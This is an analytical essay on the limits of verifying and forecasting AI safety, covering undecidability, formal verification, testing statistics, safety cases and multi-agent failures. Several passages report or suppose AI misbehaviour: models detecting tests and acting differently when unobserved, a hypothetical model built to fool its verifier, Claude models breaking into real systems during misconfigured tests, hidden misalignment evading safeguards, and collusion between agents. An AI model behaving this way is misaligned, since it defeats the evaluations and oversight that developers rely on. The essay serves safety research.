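Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) apply a version of the argument to AI in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. They imagine a model that contains a copy of the verifier and runs it on the model's own code. The model gives a misaligned answer if the verdict is "aligned" and behaves perfectly if the verdict is "misaligned", so the verifier is wrong either way.

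But Melo and colleagues stress that the theorem is about arbitrary programs. It rules out a checker that correctly answers yes or no for every possible program, but people can still prove that a particular program is safe, which is easy if the program only prints "hello". A reliable checker is also possible if it may answer "don't know". A developer who deploys only what such a checker approves will reject some safe systems, but will never deploy one that breaks the rule.

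One pass through a trained network takes a fixed number of simple operations, so it always stops, which an arbitrary program may not do. If the input is L bits long, someone could in principle check all 2ᴸ inputs. That is infeasible in practice, because a 125-character message, stored as 1,000 bits, has about 10³⁰¹ possible versions. The obstacle to verifying a single pass is therefore the amount of computation, which a proof can reduce by covering many inputs at once.

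### Stronger claims of impossibility

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) argues that making AI safe through machine learning involves a contradiction. People use machine learning because they can't write down every rule for behaving well. But to teach a model those rules by example, they would need examples covering every context, which they could produce only if they already knew the rules. Yao supports this argument with five mathematical claims, including that verifying safety is coNP-complete and that safe systems take up zero volume in the space of all possible systems.

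The contradiction disappears if safety needs only a few restrictions. Nobody can write down everything a good driver does, but an engineer can fit a limiter that cuts the power to a car's motor above 30 kilometres an hour. The engineer can then prove, without predicting where or how the car will be driven, that the motor will never push it past that speed.

When a problem is coNP-complete, one counterexample proves that the answer is no, but no known method quickly confirms a yes in every case. Yao assumes that a safety check must cover the worst possible input and that the system can learn any pattern of yes-or-no answers on a large set of inputs. The result therefore describes the hardest networks that such a design could produce, but developers can choose one that is easier to verify. Engineers who check computer chips routinely solve large instances of problems that are just as hard in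 the worst case.

The claim about volume has a similar weakness, because a designer who builds a restriction into a system isn't choosing at random. A dart thrown at random at a square will almost certainly miss the diagonal, which has no area, but anyone with a ruler can mark a point on it.

Yao concludes that no system can be both AI and "safety-critical" in the engineering sense. But in 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used an algorithm called Reluplex, which Yao cites, to prove properties of neural networks that generate collision-avoidance advice for drones. Those networks had only 300 neurons each, so the result doesn't show whether anyone could verify a large language model, but it does show that a system can be both AI and safety-critical. One of Yao's three ways forward is to limit a system's abilities so that verification stays feasible. The other two are to accept some risk that nobody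 can rule out, or to invent new approaches to safety.

In *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2025) start from computational irreducibility and Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems. Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. They argue that a generally intelligent AI must be able to carry out any computation, that such a system can't be fully predicted or controlled from outside, and that a second system built to control it would be incomplete too. They conclude that no finite hierarchy of controls can guarantee "full predictability or alignment", and recommend letting many imperfectly aligned AI systems compete.

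That conclusion treats predictability and alignment as inseparable. Rule 110, one of the cell rules that Israeli and Goldenfeld studied, is a counterexample, because it can carry out any computation but never produces the sequence 01010. The proof is short because those five cells depend only on seven cells in the row before, and none of the 128 possible arrangements of those seven produces 01010. Gödel's theorem implies that some truths about a powerful system have no proof, but not that a particular safety claim is one of them.

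Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* defines complete control as full predictability of an AI's actions together with total adherence to safety requirements, and argues that it is unattainable. By this definition, complete control is impossible if full predictability is impossible, but the system might still meet every safety requirement. Yampolskiy's proof that nobody can predict a superintelligence's every decision does not rule this out either.

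### Building only from proved parts

Melo and colleagues argue from Rice's theorem that developers should start with a few components that provably have the desired property, rather than train an arbitrary model and then try to find out whether it is aligned. Developers should combine these components only through operations that provably preserve the property. Any system built this way will have the property, however large it becomes.

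For example, a system might be built from components that always output a number between 0 and 1, combined only by multiplying or averaging two outputs. Both operations give another number between 0 and 1, so a system made of a million such steps will never output 7, even if nobody can predict its exact output.

Here, analysing the parts and combining the results works, contrary to premise 3 of the complex systems objection. It works because the designer has picked a property that the whole system has whenever every part has it. Many properties aren't like this. For example, if one program reveals the first half of a password and another reveals the second half, neither reveals the whole password, but a system containing both does.

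For models that already exist, Melo and colleagues suggest a filter. A separate program, the judge, checks each input together with the model's output. If it rejects the output, the system gives a harmless default answer instead. The system therefore never produces an output that the judge would reject, however complicated or badly trained the model is.

The guarantee depends on how reliable the judge is, and Melo and colleagues admit that defining the judge is the main difficulty in practice. Nobody knows how to write a program that recognises every harmful piece of advice, though writing one that recognises numbers above 1 is easy. The system also needs a harmless default, such as a chatbot's refusal to answer. Doing nothing is not a harmless default for an autopilot in mid-flight.

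Agents, which use a model repeatedly to carry out long tasks, create further problems. A judge that only blocks individual payments above $1,000 will approve a hundred payments of $900, so it would also have to track the total. And although each pass through the model stops, the agent may run forever, which brings back the undecidability that a single pass avoids. Melo and colleagues therefore want every AI system to contain a counter or similar mechanism that forces it into a final state after a limited number of steps. This would make it possible in principle to check whether the system is aligned, but they don't claim that it would guarantee alignment, and they note that the check could still take far too long.

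### Proofs about the world

A limit on a program's output is useful only if it prevents harm outside the computer. Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to connect the two with three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a reliable upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

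ARIA, a British government research agency, has funded work on this approach through its Safeguarded AI programme. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also recommends research on it. The report includes the related idea of extracting an algorithm that a network has learned and rewriting it as ordinary code that people can verify. This would suit some skills better than others. For example, a physicist who has worked out how to steer a rocket can usually write the method as a program, but can't write one for how they recognise their mother.

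Dalrymple and colleagues don't require a complete world model. Where possible, they want the model to "overapproximate", which means allowing for everything that could really happen and some things that couldn't. Let R be the set of outcomes that can really happen, M the set that the model allows, and B the set of forbidden outcomes. If M contains all of R and none of B, then no forbidden outcome can happen, even if nobody can predict which outcome in R will occur.

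Suppose a warehouse robot moves at up to 2 metres a second, takes half a second to react and then slows by 2 metres a second every second. At full speed, it travels 1 metre while reacting and 1 metre while braking, and stops after 1.5 seconds. Nobody can predict where the people in the warehouse will walk, so the world model allows them to move in any direction at up to 2 metres a second. In 1.5 seconds a person can cover at most 3 metres. If the robot starts to react whenever someone comes within 5 metres, it will have stopped by the time they could touch. The proof holds for every route that people might take within that speed limit.

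It fails if someone runs, if a wet floor lengthens the braking distance, or if a worker steps out from behind a shelf 3 metres away. The proof that M excludes every forbidden outcome would still be valid, but R would no longer lie inside M. The car with the limiter has the same weakness, because it can roll down a steep hill at 50 kilometres an hour with its motor off.

### Where the complexity comes back

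Andrew Dickson's main objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. When the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, its engineers had used a verification tool to guarantee that the software was free of certain internal faults. They had no proof that the rover would land safely, or even that the computer running the software wouldn't short-circuit. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. By those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

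Dickson argues that the most worrying uses of AI, such as designing dangerous viruses, are much harder to model than a landing. To predict exactly what a new virus would do to a person, researchers would have to simulate the virus and the body together, perhaps over years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, while a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. Even a perfect model would need accurate data about its starting point, and Google researchers produced 1.4 petabytes of data when they mapped just one-millionth of a human brain. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly describes the biology needed for such proofs as a thousand years of progress. Hatfield-Dodds favours using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for other safety work.

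A reader replied that Dickson was attacking a claim that supporters of formal verification didn't need to make. They had suggested DNA synthesisers that provably can't produce certain known pathogens. A machine could do this by comparing each order with a list of forbidden sequences, without simulating a human body. Dickson can answer that Dalrymple and colleagues also discuss a far more ambitious goal, proving for any DNA sequence that the risk of harmful use stays below a set limit. The narrower guarantee is achievable because it covers only the sequences on the list, so the synthesiser would still make a new virus that isn't on it.

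Supporters also reply that AI will make verification much easier. Dickson doubted that AI would help much before it was too late. That now looks too pessimistic about proofs, because AI systems have since proved long-standing conjectures. Better provers should help with the verifier but less with the world model, since claims about how slippery a floor gets or how a virus spreads have to come from observation. Proof can also be combined with testing. Chip designers often prove that small parts of a chip are correct, such as the circuit for division, and then run random tests on the whole chip.

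Doubt about the world model limits what any proof can guarantee. The chance of a failure is at most the chance that the model is wrong plus the chance of a failure if it is right. If the verifier shows that the second chance is below one in a billion, but there is a 1% chance that the model leaves out something important, the chance of a failure could still be slightly above 1%. A stronger proof wouldn't reduce that figure noticeably, but better measurements might.

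Developers have already been wrong about much simpler assumptions. A model can't attack outside computers from a machine that isn't connected to them. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four occasions when Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the tests were misconfigured and the connection was live. Verifying every line of the simulation's code would not have prevented this unless the proof had also covered the connection.

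### How much testing can establish

Developers rely heavily on tests when nobody can prove a system safe. If a model fails in a fraction p of cases and the tests are independent, the chance of no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.1% and n = 3,000, this is about 5%. So a developer who has run 3,000 tests without a failure can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%, in the sense that a higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. One failure in the 3,000 tests would raise this upper limit to about 0.16%.

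To show with 95% confidence that a model's failure rate is below p, its developer needs roughly 3/p tests without a failure. For a rate of one in a million, that is about three million tests. This may be practical for short questions, but not for projects that each take an agent days.

The rate must be lower for failures that do more damage. Yao borrows a rule from risk analysis, F × Nᵅ ≤ k, where F is how often people will tolerate an accident that kills N people, α is at least 1, and k is a constant. With α = 1, a society that accepts an accident killing 10 people once a century would accept one killing 10,000 people only once in 100,000 years. Showing that the worst accidents are rare enough therefore requires evidence about the rarest failures, which testing is least able to provide.

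The calculation also assumes that the tests are a fair sample of the conditions in which people will use the model. Suppose a model always fails on one type of request, but only one request in 10,000 is of that type. There is a 74% chance that 3,000 random tests will miss it. If they do, the developer will correctly conclude that the failure rate, which is actually 0.01%, is below 0.1%. But if someone then posts the request online and it grows to 5% of traffic, the failure rate will rise to 5%, although the model hasn't changed. *The Perilous State of Frontier AI* points out that tests take place in predefined settings, while deployed models face endless possibilities, including deliberate attacks.

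Anthropic's search for the break-ins shows how much a measured rate depends on which cases are included. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, and found three break-ins, a rate of one in 47,000. It then found a fourth among transcripts that the search had missed, and scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds, which turned up nothing else as serious. Four in 481 million is about one in 120 million, roughly 2,500 times lower than the first rate. The first rate is the relevant one for anyone about to give Claude a hacking task and a live internet connection.

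Test results can be even less informative if the model can detect signs that it is being tested. Let t be the fraction of tests that the model detects, and q the rate at which it would misbehave when it detects no sign of a test. If it always behaves well in the tests it detects, its failure rate across all tests is (1 − t)q. If t is 99%, a developer who sees no failures in 3,000 tests learns only that 0.01 × q is below 0.1%, so q could be almost 10%. If the model detects every test, she learns nothing about q.

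Developers therefore need to know t, which is hard to measure. They can count how often a model mentions that it might be in a test, but an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 found that it sometimes treated a situation as a test without saying so. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its analysis that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that companies publish their models' scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on those tests.

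### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants and railways write them because no single test or proof covers everything that could go wrong. An AI developer can argue that a model can't cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would prevent one, or that the model wouldn't cause one even if it could.

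Anthropic used all three arguments in its August report, which covers the risk that its models act harmfully of their own accord in high-stakes settings. The report makes eight main claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they have managed to hide. Another is that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in every setting is very unlikely to exist without the company knowing. A third is that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment does exist.

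These claims partly back each other up. To use invented numbers, if there is a 2% chance of hidden misalignment and a 30% chance that the safeguards would then fail, the risk from this source is at most 0.6%. But a model clever enough to hide its misalignment might also be good at evading safeguards, so the second number has to be estimated for that kind of model, not an average one. In practice, both numbers would be matters of judgement, like those in Carlsmith's forecast of catastrophe. A safety case that concludes the risk is low is itself a risk forecast, so a critic who rejects all such forecasts must reject it too.

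Part of the argument is induction from experience with earlier, similar models. Anthropic acknowledges that this could fail because abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". The company has also become less confident. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged the risk of a model's own actions contributing to a catastrophe to be "very low, but not fully negligible". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's newer report, says Anthropic has raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

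METR, the non-profit that measures AI time horizons, has reviewed several of these reports and repeatedly accepted the conclusion while criticising the argument. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The case relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model, in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based only on the evidence in the report. It agreed because evidence since the model's release, including METR's own tests, indicated that the model couldn't automate the research.

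Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote the October review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk from misalignment was probably low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version gave them a lower opinion of its monitoring than the published evidence would have. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions.

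Unlike the other two arguments, an argument from limited ability doesn't depend on knowing a model's goals or how it will behave in untested circumstances. It only requires showing that the model can't carry out a catastrophic plan. The complex systems objection has little force against this argument as long as people can measure the limit of a model's abilities, but that limit rises with each new model.

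METR is already finding it hard to measure what AI models can do. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model made mistakes on an open-ended task. By November, METR was less comfortable. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

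Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, thinks it is too early to talk of verifying safety cases. Companies' claims about losing control of AI are too general for anyone to confirm or refute, and no company has published a set of claims that covers all the important questions. Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to produce much more evidence first, and to publish enough of it that other scientists can reach their own conclusions, which they often can't do now. Readers of the October review know that some unpublished examples lowered METR's opinion of Anthropic's monitoring, but they can't examine those examples.

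## Do tests of single AI systems carry over to many systems acting together?

Anthropic's safety cases cover its own models, but those models increasingly work alongside people, ordinary software and other companies' AI. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that developers build and test AI systems in isolation even though the systems will soon interact with each other.

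The complex systems objection may be stronger for many interacting systems than for a single network. A developer can copy a trained network, rerun it under the same conditions and retrain it if it fails, but nobody can do this with an economy full of AI agents. The agents belong to different owners, and no one designs or trains the whole system. They also adapt to each other, much as Steinhardt's commuters adapt to a new road.

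Tests of a single system can mislead even if the agents never interact. Suppose 100 agents run on the same model, and tests show that each fails on 0.1% of days. That averages one failure every ten days. If the failures are independent, they will nearly always happen one at a time. If they all have the same cause, such as a type of input that the model mishandles, all 100 agents will fail together about once every three years. The average is the same in both cases, so you can't tell from testing one agent which case you have. Kolt and colleagues worry about the second case because many products now depend on a few widely used models, so a minor defect in one could cause failures in many places.

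### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed a theory of accidents in complex systems after the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979. In the encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, he argues that some systems will eventually have serious accidents, however hard people try to prevent them. These systems have interactive complexity, which means that small failures can combine in ways that designers didn't foresee and operators can't quickly understand. They also have tight coupling, which means that there is little slack, so a failure spreads before anyone can contain it.

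A university is complex but loosely coupled, because somebody can stand in for an absent teacher. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so when one part fails, engineers can at least understand what is happening. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled.

In a simple model of coupled parts, each failure triggers m further failures on average. If m is below 1, one initial failure leads to an average total of 1 + m + m² + … = 1/(1 − m) failures, which is 2 when m is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. If m is above 1, the cascade can keep growing until no parts are left to fail. Testing a part by itself can measure how often it fails, but not how many other failures each failure triggers.

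At Three Mile Island, four things went wrong at once. Three had happened before, and the fourth was the failure of a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of these failures. Together, the failures produced correct but misleading instrument readings, and the operators made matters worse by doing what they had been trained to do. More than half of the core melted. "The system caused the accident, not the operators," Perrow wrote in a book quoted by *High reliability organizations* (2019), a post on the blog Understanding Society.

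Perrow calls such accidents "normal" because they are inescapable, not because they are common. Catastrophes are rarer still, because they need several further conditions. In 1984, a gas leak from a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people. The US government later counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as deadly, but each lacked another condition, such as a large population nearby or wind blowing toward it.

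Other researchers replied that some organisations run dangerous, complicated operations with very few accidents. A chapter of *Organizing for Reliability* describes the best as "nearly error free". The standard examples are air traffic control and flight operations on aircraft carriers, where even the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing. These researchers credit habits such as constantly looking for small failures and letting the people with the most relevant experience make decisions in a crisis.

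Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, criticise both sides. Perrow's theory implies that complex, tightly coupled industries should have the most accidents. He put aircraft and nuclear weapons in that group, but commercial aircraft rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident. Mining, which he considered much simpler, has a long record of deadly accidents. Perrow admitted that he might sometimes have judged an industry's complexity by its accident rate, which would make the theory circular.

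The optimists studied organisations that were already safe, so their studies can't show that good habits made those organisations safe. The organisations also had stable technology that they understood almost completely, and safety was usually one of their main purposes. AI developers have neither stable technology nor that level of understanding. Safety may be one of their main purposes, but they have to balance it against competition.

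Leveson and colleagues argue that safety is a property of a whole system, not of its parts. One of their examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which crashed during its descent. Its legs produced a brief false signal when they unfolded, as engineers had expected. The software followed its specification, which led it to treat the signal as a landing and switch off the engines. Every component worked as intended, so testing the components more thoroughly would not have helped.

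This doesn't make accidents inevitable, because engineers can choose how tightly to couple a system. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft far apart, which gives them time to correct mistakes. But that approach depends on somebody having authority over the whole system, as an aviation regulator has over where airlines fly. Nobody has comparable authority over all the AI agents that might affect each other.

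### The crash of 6 May 2010

Financial markets were among the first places where many automated systems interacted without a common designer. On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered in a little over half an hour. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote the official report by the two agencies that regulate US futures and share trading, and add their own analysis of individual trading accounts.

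The crash began with the E-mini, a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. At 2:32 p.m., on a day when traders were already nervous, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The program's target was 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price. If 20,000 contracts had changed hands, the target for the next minute would be 1,800, and if 100,000 had, it would be 9,000. This rule is sensible as long as heavy trading means plenty of willing buyers. But that afternoon, volume rose as the price fell, so the program's target rose too.

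At first, other traders absorbed the sales. Many were intermediaries, who buy from anyone in a hurry to sell and hold the contracts until they find another buyer. They limit how much they hold, and Kirilenko and colleagues found that the intermediaries' combined net holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts, compared with the 75,000 on offer. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, bought the cheap E-minis and sold the corresponding shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

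By 2:45, the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and buy orders had fallen to less than 1% of their morning level. An automatic safeguard then paused E-mini trading for five seconds. The price steadied and began to recover.

Many individual shares kept falling, partly because investors had left standing orders to sell if the price dropped. In 20 minutes, people and programs made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. According to the SEC, the stock market regulator, shares in Procter & Gamble fell by about 37%, and another company's shares, which began and ended the day above $40, traded for a penny at one point.

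In *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010), a futures regulator, concluded that there was "no one culprit". The trading records support this. Kirilenko and colleagues found no difference between how high-frequency traders, the fastest and most active intermediaries, responded to price changes during the crash and on the three previous days. Checking those traders' programs on an ordinary day would therefore have shown the same behaviour and no crash. Slower intermediaries did change their behaviour. Researchers disagree about how aggressively the mutual fund's program sold. One data company argues that the program never placed orders designed to trade immediately, while another study found that half of its orders were designed to do so.

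Economists had predicted that such crashes could happen, though nobody predicted one for that afternoon. Kirilenko and colleagues cite a 2008 model by Huang and Wang in which a sudden rush of sell orders overwhelms the intermediaries and causes a crash without any bad news. The exchange had also built its five-second pause to stop such cascades, and its engineers didn't need to know which programs would start one.

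Trading programs in 2010 followed simple rules, whereas an AI agent might realise that a penny is an absurd price for a $40 share. But if many agents run on the same model, they might all make the same mistake. Zigrand, Shin and Beunza (2011) warned in *Feedback Effects and Changes in the Diversity of Trading Strategies* that traders' apparent diversity may be illusory and disappear under stress, even though the programs they were writing about came from many different developers.

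### Groups of language models

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested whether a group of language models can develop a bias that its members don't have. They made 24 copies of a model and repeatedly paired them at random. In each round, both copies in a pair chose a "name" from a list of ten letters. Each gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The researchers showed each copy its last five interactions but didn't tell it that it belonged to a larger group.

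The researchers repeated the experiment with three versions of Llama and with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Groups of every model settled on a single name, even though each agent had reason to agree only with its current partner. A mathematical model developed for human conventions described the process well.

Under that model, every name should also be equally likely to win if the agents have no initial preference. Claude and the oldest Llama showed no significant preference in their first choices, but groups of each settled on some names much more often than others.

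To find out why, Ashery and colleagues reduced the list to two names, Q and M. With no history, a Llama 3.1 agent chose M 50.8% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from chance. It still had no clear preference after one interaction, but a bias appeared after two. If an agent had failed to match its partner both times, it went back to M 85% of the time after playing M and then Q, but went back to Q only 45% of the time after playing Q and then M. Averaged over the eight most likely histories after two interactions, the chance of choosing M was 56%. Agents that chose M then met more partners who had also chosen it, which strengthened the preference until the whole group used M.

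Ashery and colleagues conclude that the collective bias is hard to deduce from isolated agents. But they traced its origin by giving a single agent different histories and recording its choices, so analysing the parts did work here. The usual test had not revealed the bias because the agent in it had no history.

The number of possible histories grows very quickly. With two names, each interaction has four possible results, so five interactions have 4⁵, or 1,024, histories. With ten names, there are 100⁵, or ten billion. Agents that converse freely have far more, and no developer could test them all.

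Ashery and colleagues also tried to overturn a convention once a group had settled on it, by adding agents that always used the other name. Experiments with people suggest that about 25% of a group must commit to a change before everyone else follows. For the language models, the share needed ranged from 2%, or one agent in 48, to 67%, depending on the model and on which name the group was using. Some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the less favoured name without any committed agents. A threshold measured for one model may therefore be badly wrong for another.

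These experiments used identical agents, meaningless letters and models that are now old. They show that a group can have tendencies that standard tests of its members miss, but they don't show that those tendencies are likely to be dangerous.

Hammond and colleagues ran an experiment with more obvious risks. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 to move right for emergency vehicles, as American drivers do, and another to move left, following Indian rules. When the two copies shared a road in simulations, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 cases, compared with 2 of 40 for untrained copies. Each trained copy would have done well among others like itself, so testing it in its own country would not have revealed the problem.

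They call this failure miscoordination, because both agents wanted the same outcome. They distinguish it from conflict and collusion. In conflict, agents with different goals end up worse off than they could have been by cooperating. In collusion, agents that people want to compete cooperate instead, for example by keeping prices high. They expect miscoordination to become less common as AI systems get better at communicating, but greater ability could make conflict and collusion worse. Aligning each agent with its owner doesn't prevent conflict, because owners have conflicting interests.

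### Assurances about the whole

A developer could test agents in groups, as Hammond and colleagues recommend. This is feasible in an automated warehouse, where one company chooses every robot, but much harder when anyone can add an agent. Ten different agents can form 1,013 groups of two or more, even before counting groups with multiple copies of the same agent. Testing a group also can't rule out that a single newcomer would change its behavior, as happened in one of Ashery and colleagues' experiments.

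Assurances about individual models therefore don't extend to the models acting together, unless they concern a property that still holds when the models act together, like the properties Melo and colleagues want developers to build on. Sensible trading isn't such a property, because a market can crash even if each agent in it trades sensibly on a normal day.

Limits on the whole system can support a stronger assurance because they work without anyone predicting how the agents will interact. The five-second pause in E-mini trading worked this way, but it didn't cover the shares that traded for pennies elsewhere. Whoever designs such a limit therefore has to know what the system includes.

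### Forecasts of accidents

Forecasters are in a better position if they predict a general kind of accident. A forecaster who expects groups of AI agents to cause sudden market disruptions can point to the crash of 2010, a theory that explains it and experiments in which groups behave unlike their members. She can't say when the next disruption will come or which agents will start it, but insurers also make a profit without knowing when the next house fire will happen or which house will burn.

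But she can't justify her forecast with interactive complexity and tight coupling alone, because Perrow's theory was often wrong about which industries were dangerous. She also needs records of accidents and near misses, like the count of 17 chemical releases.

Forecasts of larger failures depend heavily on how tightly AI systems are coupled to other systems. Kolt and colleagues give the example of AI that controls the water supply cooling the data centres where AI runs, so that one failure could lead to another. Before the year 2000, many people feared that computers unable to handle the new date would set off a worldwide cascade of failures. Many systems did fail, but the failures stayed isolated. Perrow partly credited extensive repairs beforehand, but also concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than he and others had thought.

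An accident of this sort can happen even if no AI system has a harmful goal. Evidence for such accidents therefore does little to support Yudkowsky and Soares's forecast that a superintelligence will deliberately take control. For the same reason, we should not expect many fewer accidents just because tests show that individual models have harmless goals.

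## What to do when neither danger nor safety can be estimated

Even if complexity makes both precise risk forecasts and firm safety assurances impossible, people still have to decide whether to keep building more powerful AI. The economist Tyler Cowen and the blogger Scott Alexander argued about this decision in March 2023.

### Cowen and Alexander

Cowen (2023), in *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, held that nobody is good at predicting the long-term effects of a radical new technology. When printing began, no one foresaw that it would contribute to the scientific revolution or to wars of religion. He recommended "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario for the distant future is unlikely, including one in which AI destroys humanity. He also suspected that long arguments about the future make people too gloomy, because it is easier to describe how everything could be destroyed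 than how it would hold together. He concluded that "we should take the plunge" with AI.

Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (MR is Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution). The fallacy is to argue that because nobody knows how things will go, they will be fine. Suppose astronomers saw a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody could predict what it would do, but that would be no reason to assume it was safe.

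Alexander tried several ways to repair Cowen's argument. One was to point out that people have made perhaps a hundred major inventions since agriculture and none has killed everyone. But Alexander also counts about a dozen times that a more intelligent species descended from an earlier one, and says the newer species wiped out its predecessor each time. Choosing between these comparisons requires an argument, and Narayanan and Kapoor found the same problem with reference classes in forecasts of catastrophe.

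Another way to estimate the risk is to count scenarios. If humanity dies in one of a hundred possible futures, the risk is 1% only if all the futures are equally likely, and anyone can lower that figure by splitting a harmless future into several. Cowen can also be right that every specific extinction scenario is unlikely while the total risk is substantial. If there are 200 different ways for AI to destroy humanity, each with a probability of 0.1%, and no two can happen together, the total risk is 20%.

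Alexander's own rule for total uncertainty has a similar fault. He says someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. Take three statements: AI will kill everyone, AI will spare us and cure most diseases, and AI will spare us without curing most diseases. Exactly one of them must be true, but the rule gives them a total probability of 150%. Alexander didn't use this rule for his 33% estimate of the risk of extinction, which he says he reached by thinking about the question at length.

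### The cost of stopping

Cowen has a better argument, which Alexander doesn't address in his reply. Cowen imagines a critic asking whether he would board a plane without knowing if it could land safely. He answers that staying on the ground isn't an option. In his view, Americans have lived through an unusual period of physical safety and slow technological change, which is ending regardless of what they do about AI. If they halted AI, they would still face wars and other threats to human survival, but without the help AI might have given.

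The strongest form of the argument is that halting AI is also a gamble on a future nobody can foresee, so if uncertainty counts against going ahead, it also counts against halting.

That puts the two options on the same footing, but it doesn't favour going ahead with AI. To argue for going ahead, Cowen predicts that the benefits of AI will considerably outweigh the harm, that China might take the lead if America waits, and that no international agreement is possible. These are claims about the medium-term future of a complicated world, which he says no one is good at predicting. A passenger who has to fly eventually can also ask for an inspection before take-off. Cowen doesn't object to inspections as such, since he supports work on alignment and has funded some of it. The remaining dispute is over how much to give up for safety.

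### Choosing without a probability

Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000 units and its probability, p, is somewhere between 0.1% and 10%, but nobody can justify a more exact figure. A precaution that costs c units would halve the probability. The expected loss is 1,000p without the precaution and 500p + c with it, so the precaution is worth buying if p is above c/500. If it costs 10 units, p has to be above 2%. Since p could be above or below 2%, expected value can't be used to decide whether to buy the precaution.

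One way out is to minimise the worst regret. Regret is the difference between the expected loss from what you chose and the expected loss from the best choice you could have made, had you known p. If p is really 0.1%, the precaution saves only half a unit, so paying 10 for it wastes 9.5. If p is really 10%, the precaution saves 50 units, so refusing to pay 10 for it costs you 40. The worst regret is smaller if you buy. At a price of 30 units, it is smaller if you don't:

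| Price of the precaution | Worst regret if you buy it | Worst regret if you don't |
|---|---|---|
| 10 units | 9.5 | 40 |
| 30 units | 29.5 | 20 |

The two regrets are equal at a price of 25.25 units. Assuming that p is 5.05%, the midpoint of the range, gives the same break-even price. The method therefore still requires some forecasting, since somebody has to defend the ends of the range. If a critic could show that p is at most 3%, the worst regret from refusing the 10-unit precaution would fall from 40 to 5, and refusing it would be the better choice under this method.

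A very cautious person could reasonably use a different rule and look only at the worst expected loss. When the price of the precaution is 30, that loss is 100 units without it and 80 with it, so she would buy it, although someone minimising regret would not. We can't tell from the complexity of AI which of them is right.

Cowen's point about unforeseeable losses fits into the same calculation. Suppose the loss from taking the precaution is uncertain and could be anything from 10 to 60 units. The worst regret from taking it is then 59.5, more than the 40 you risk by refusing. Cowen's argument is therefore much stronger against an indefinite halt to AI research, where the losses might be that uncertain, than against a month of extra testing, where they probably aren't.

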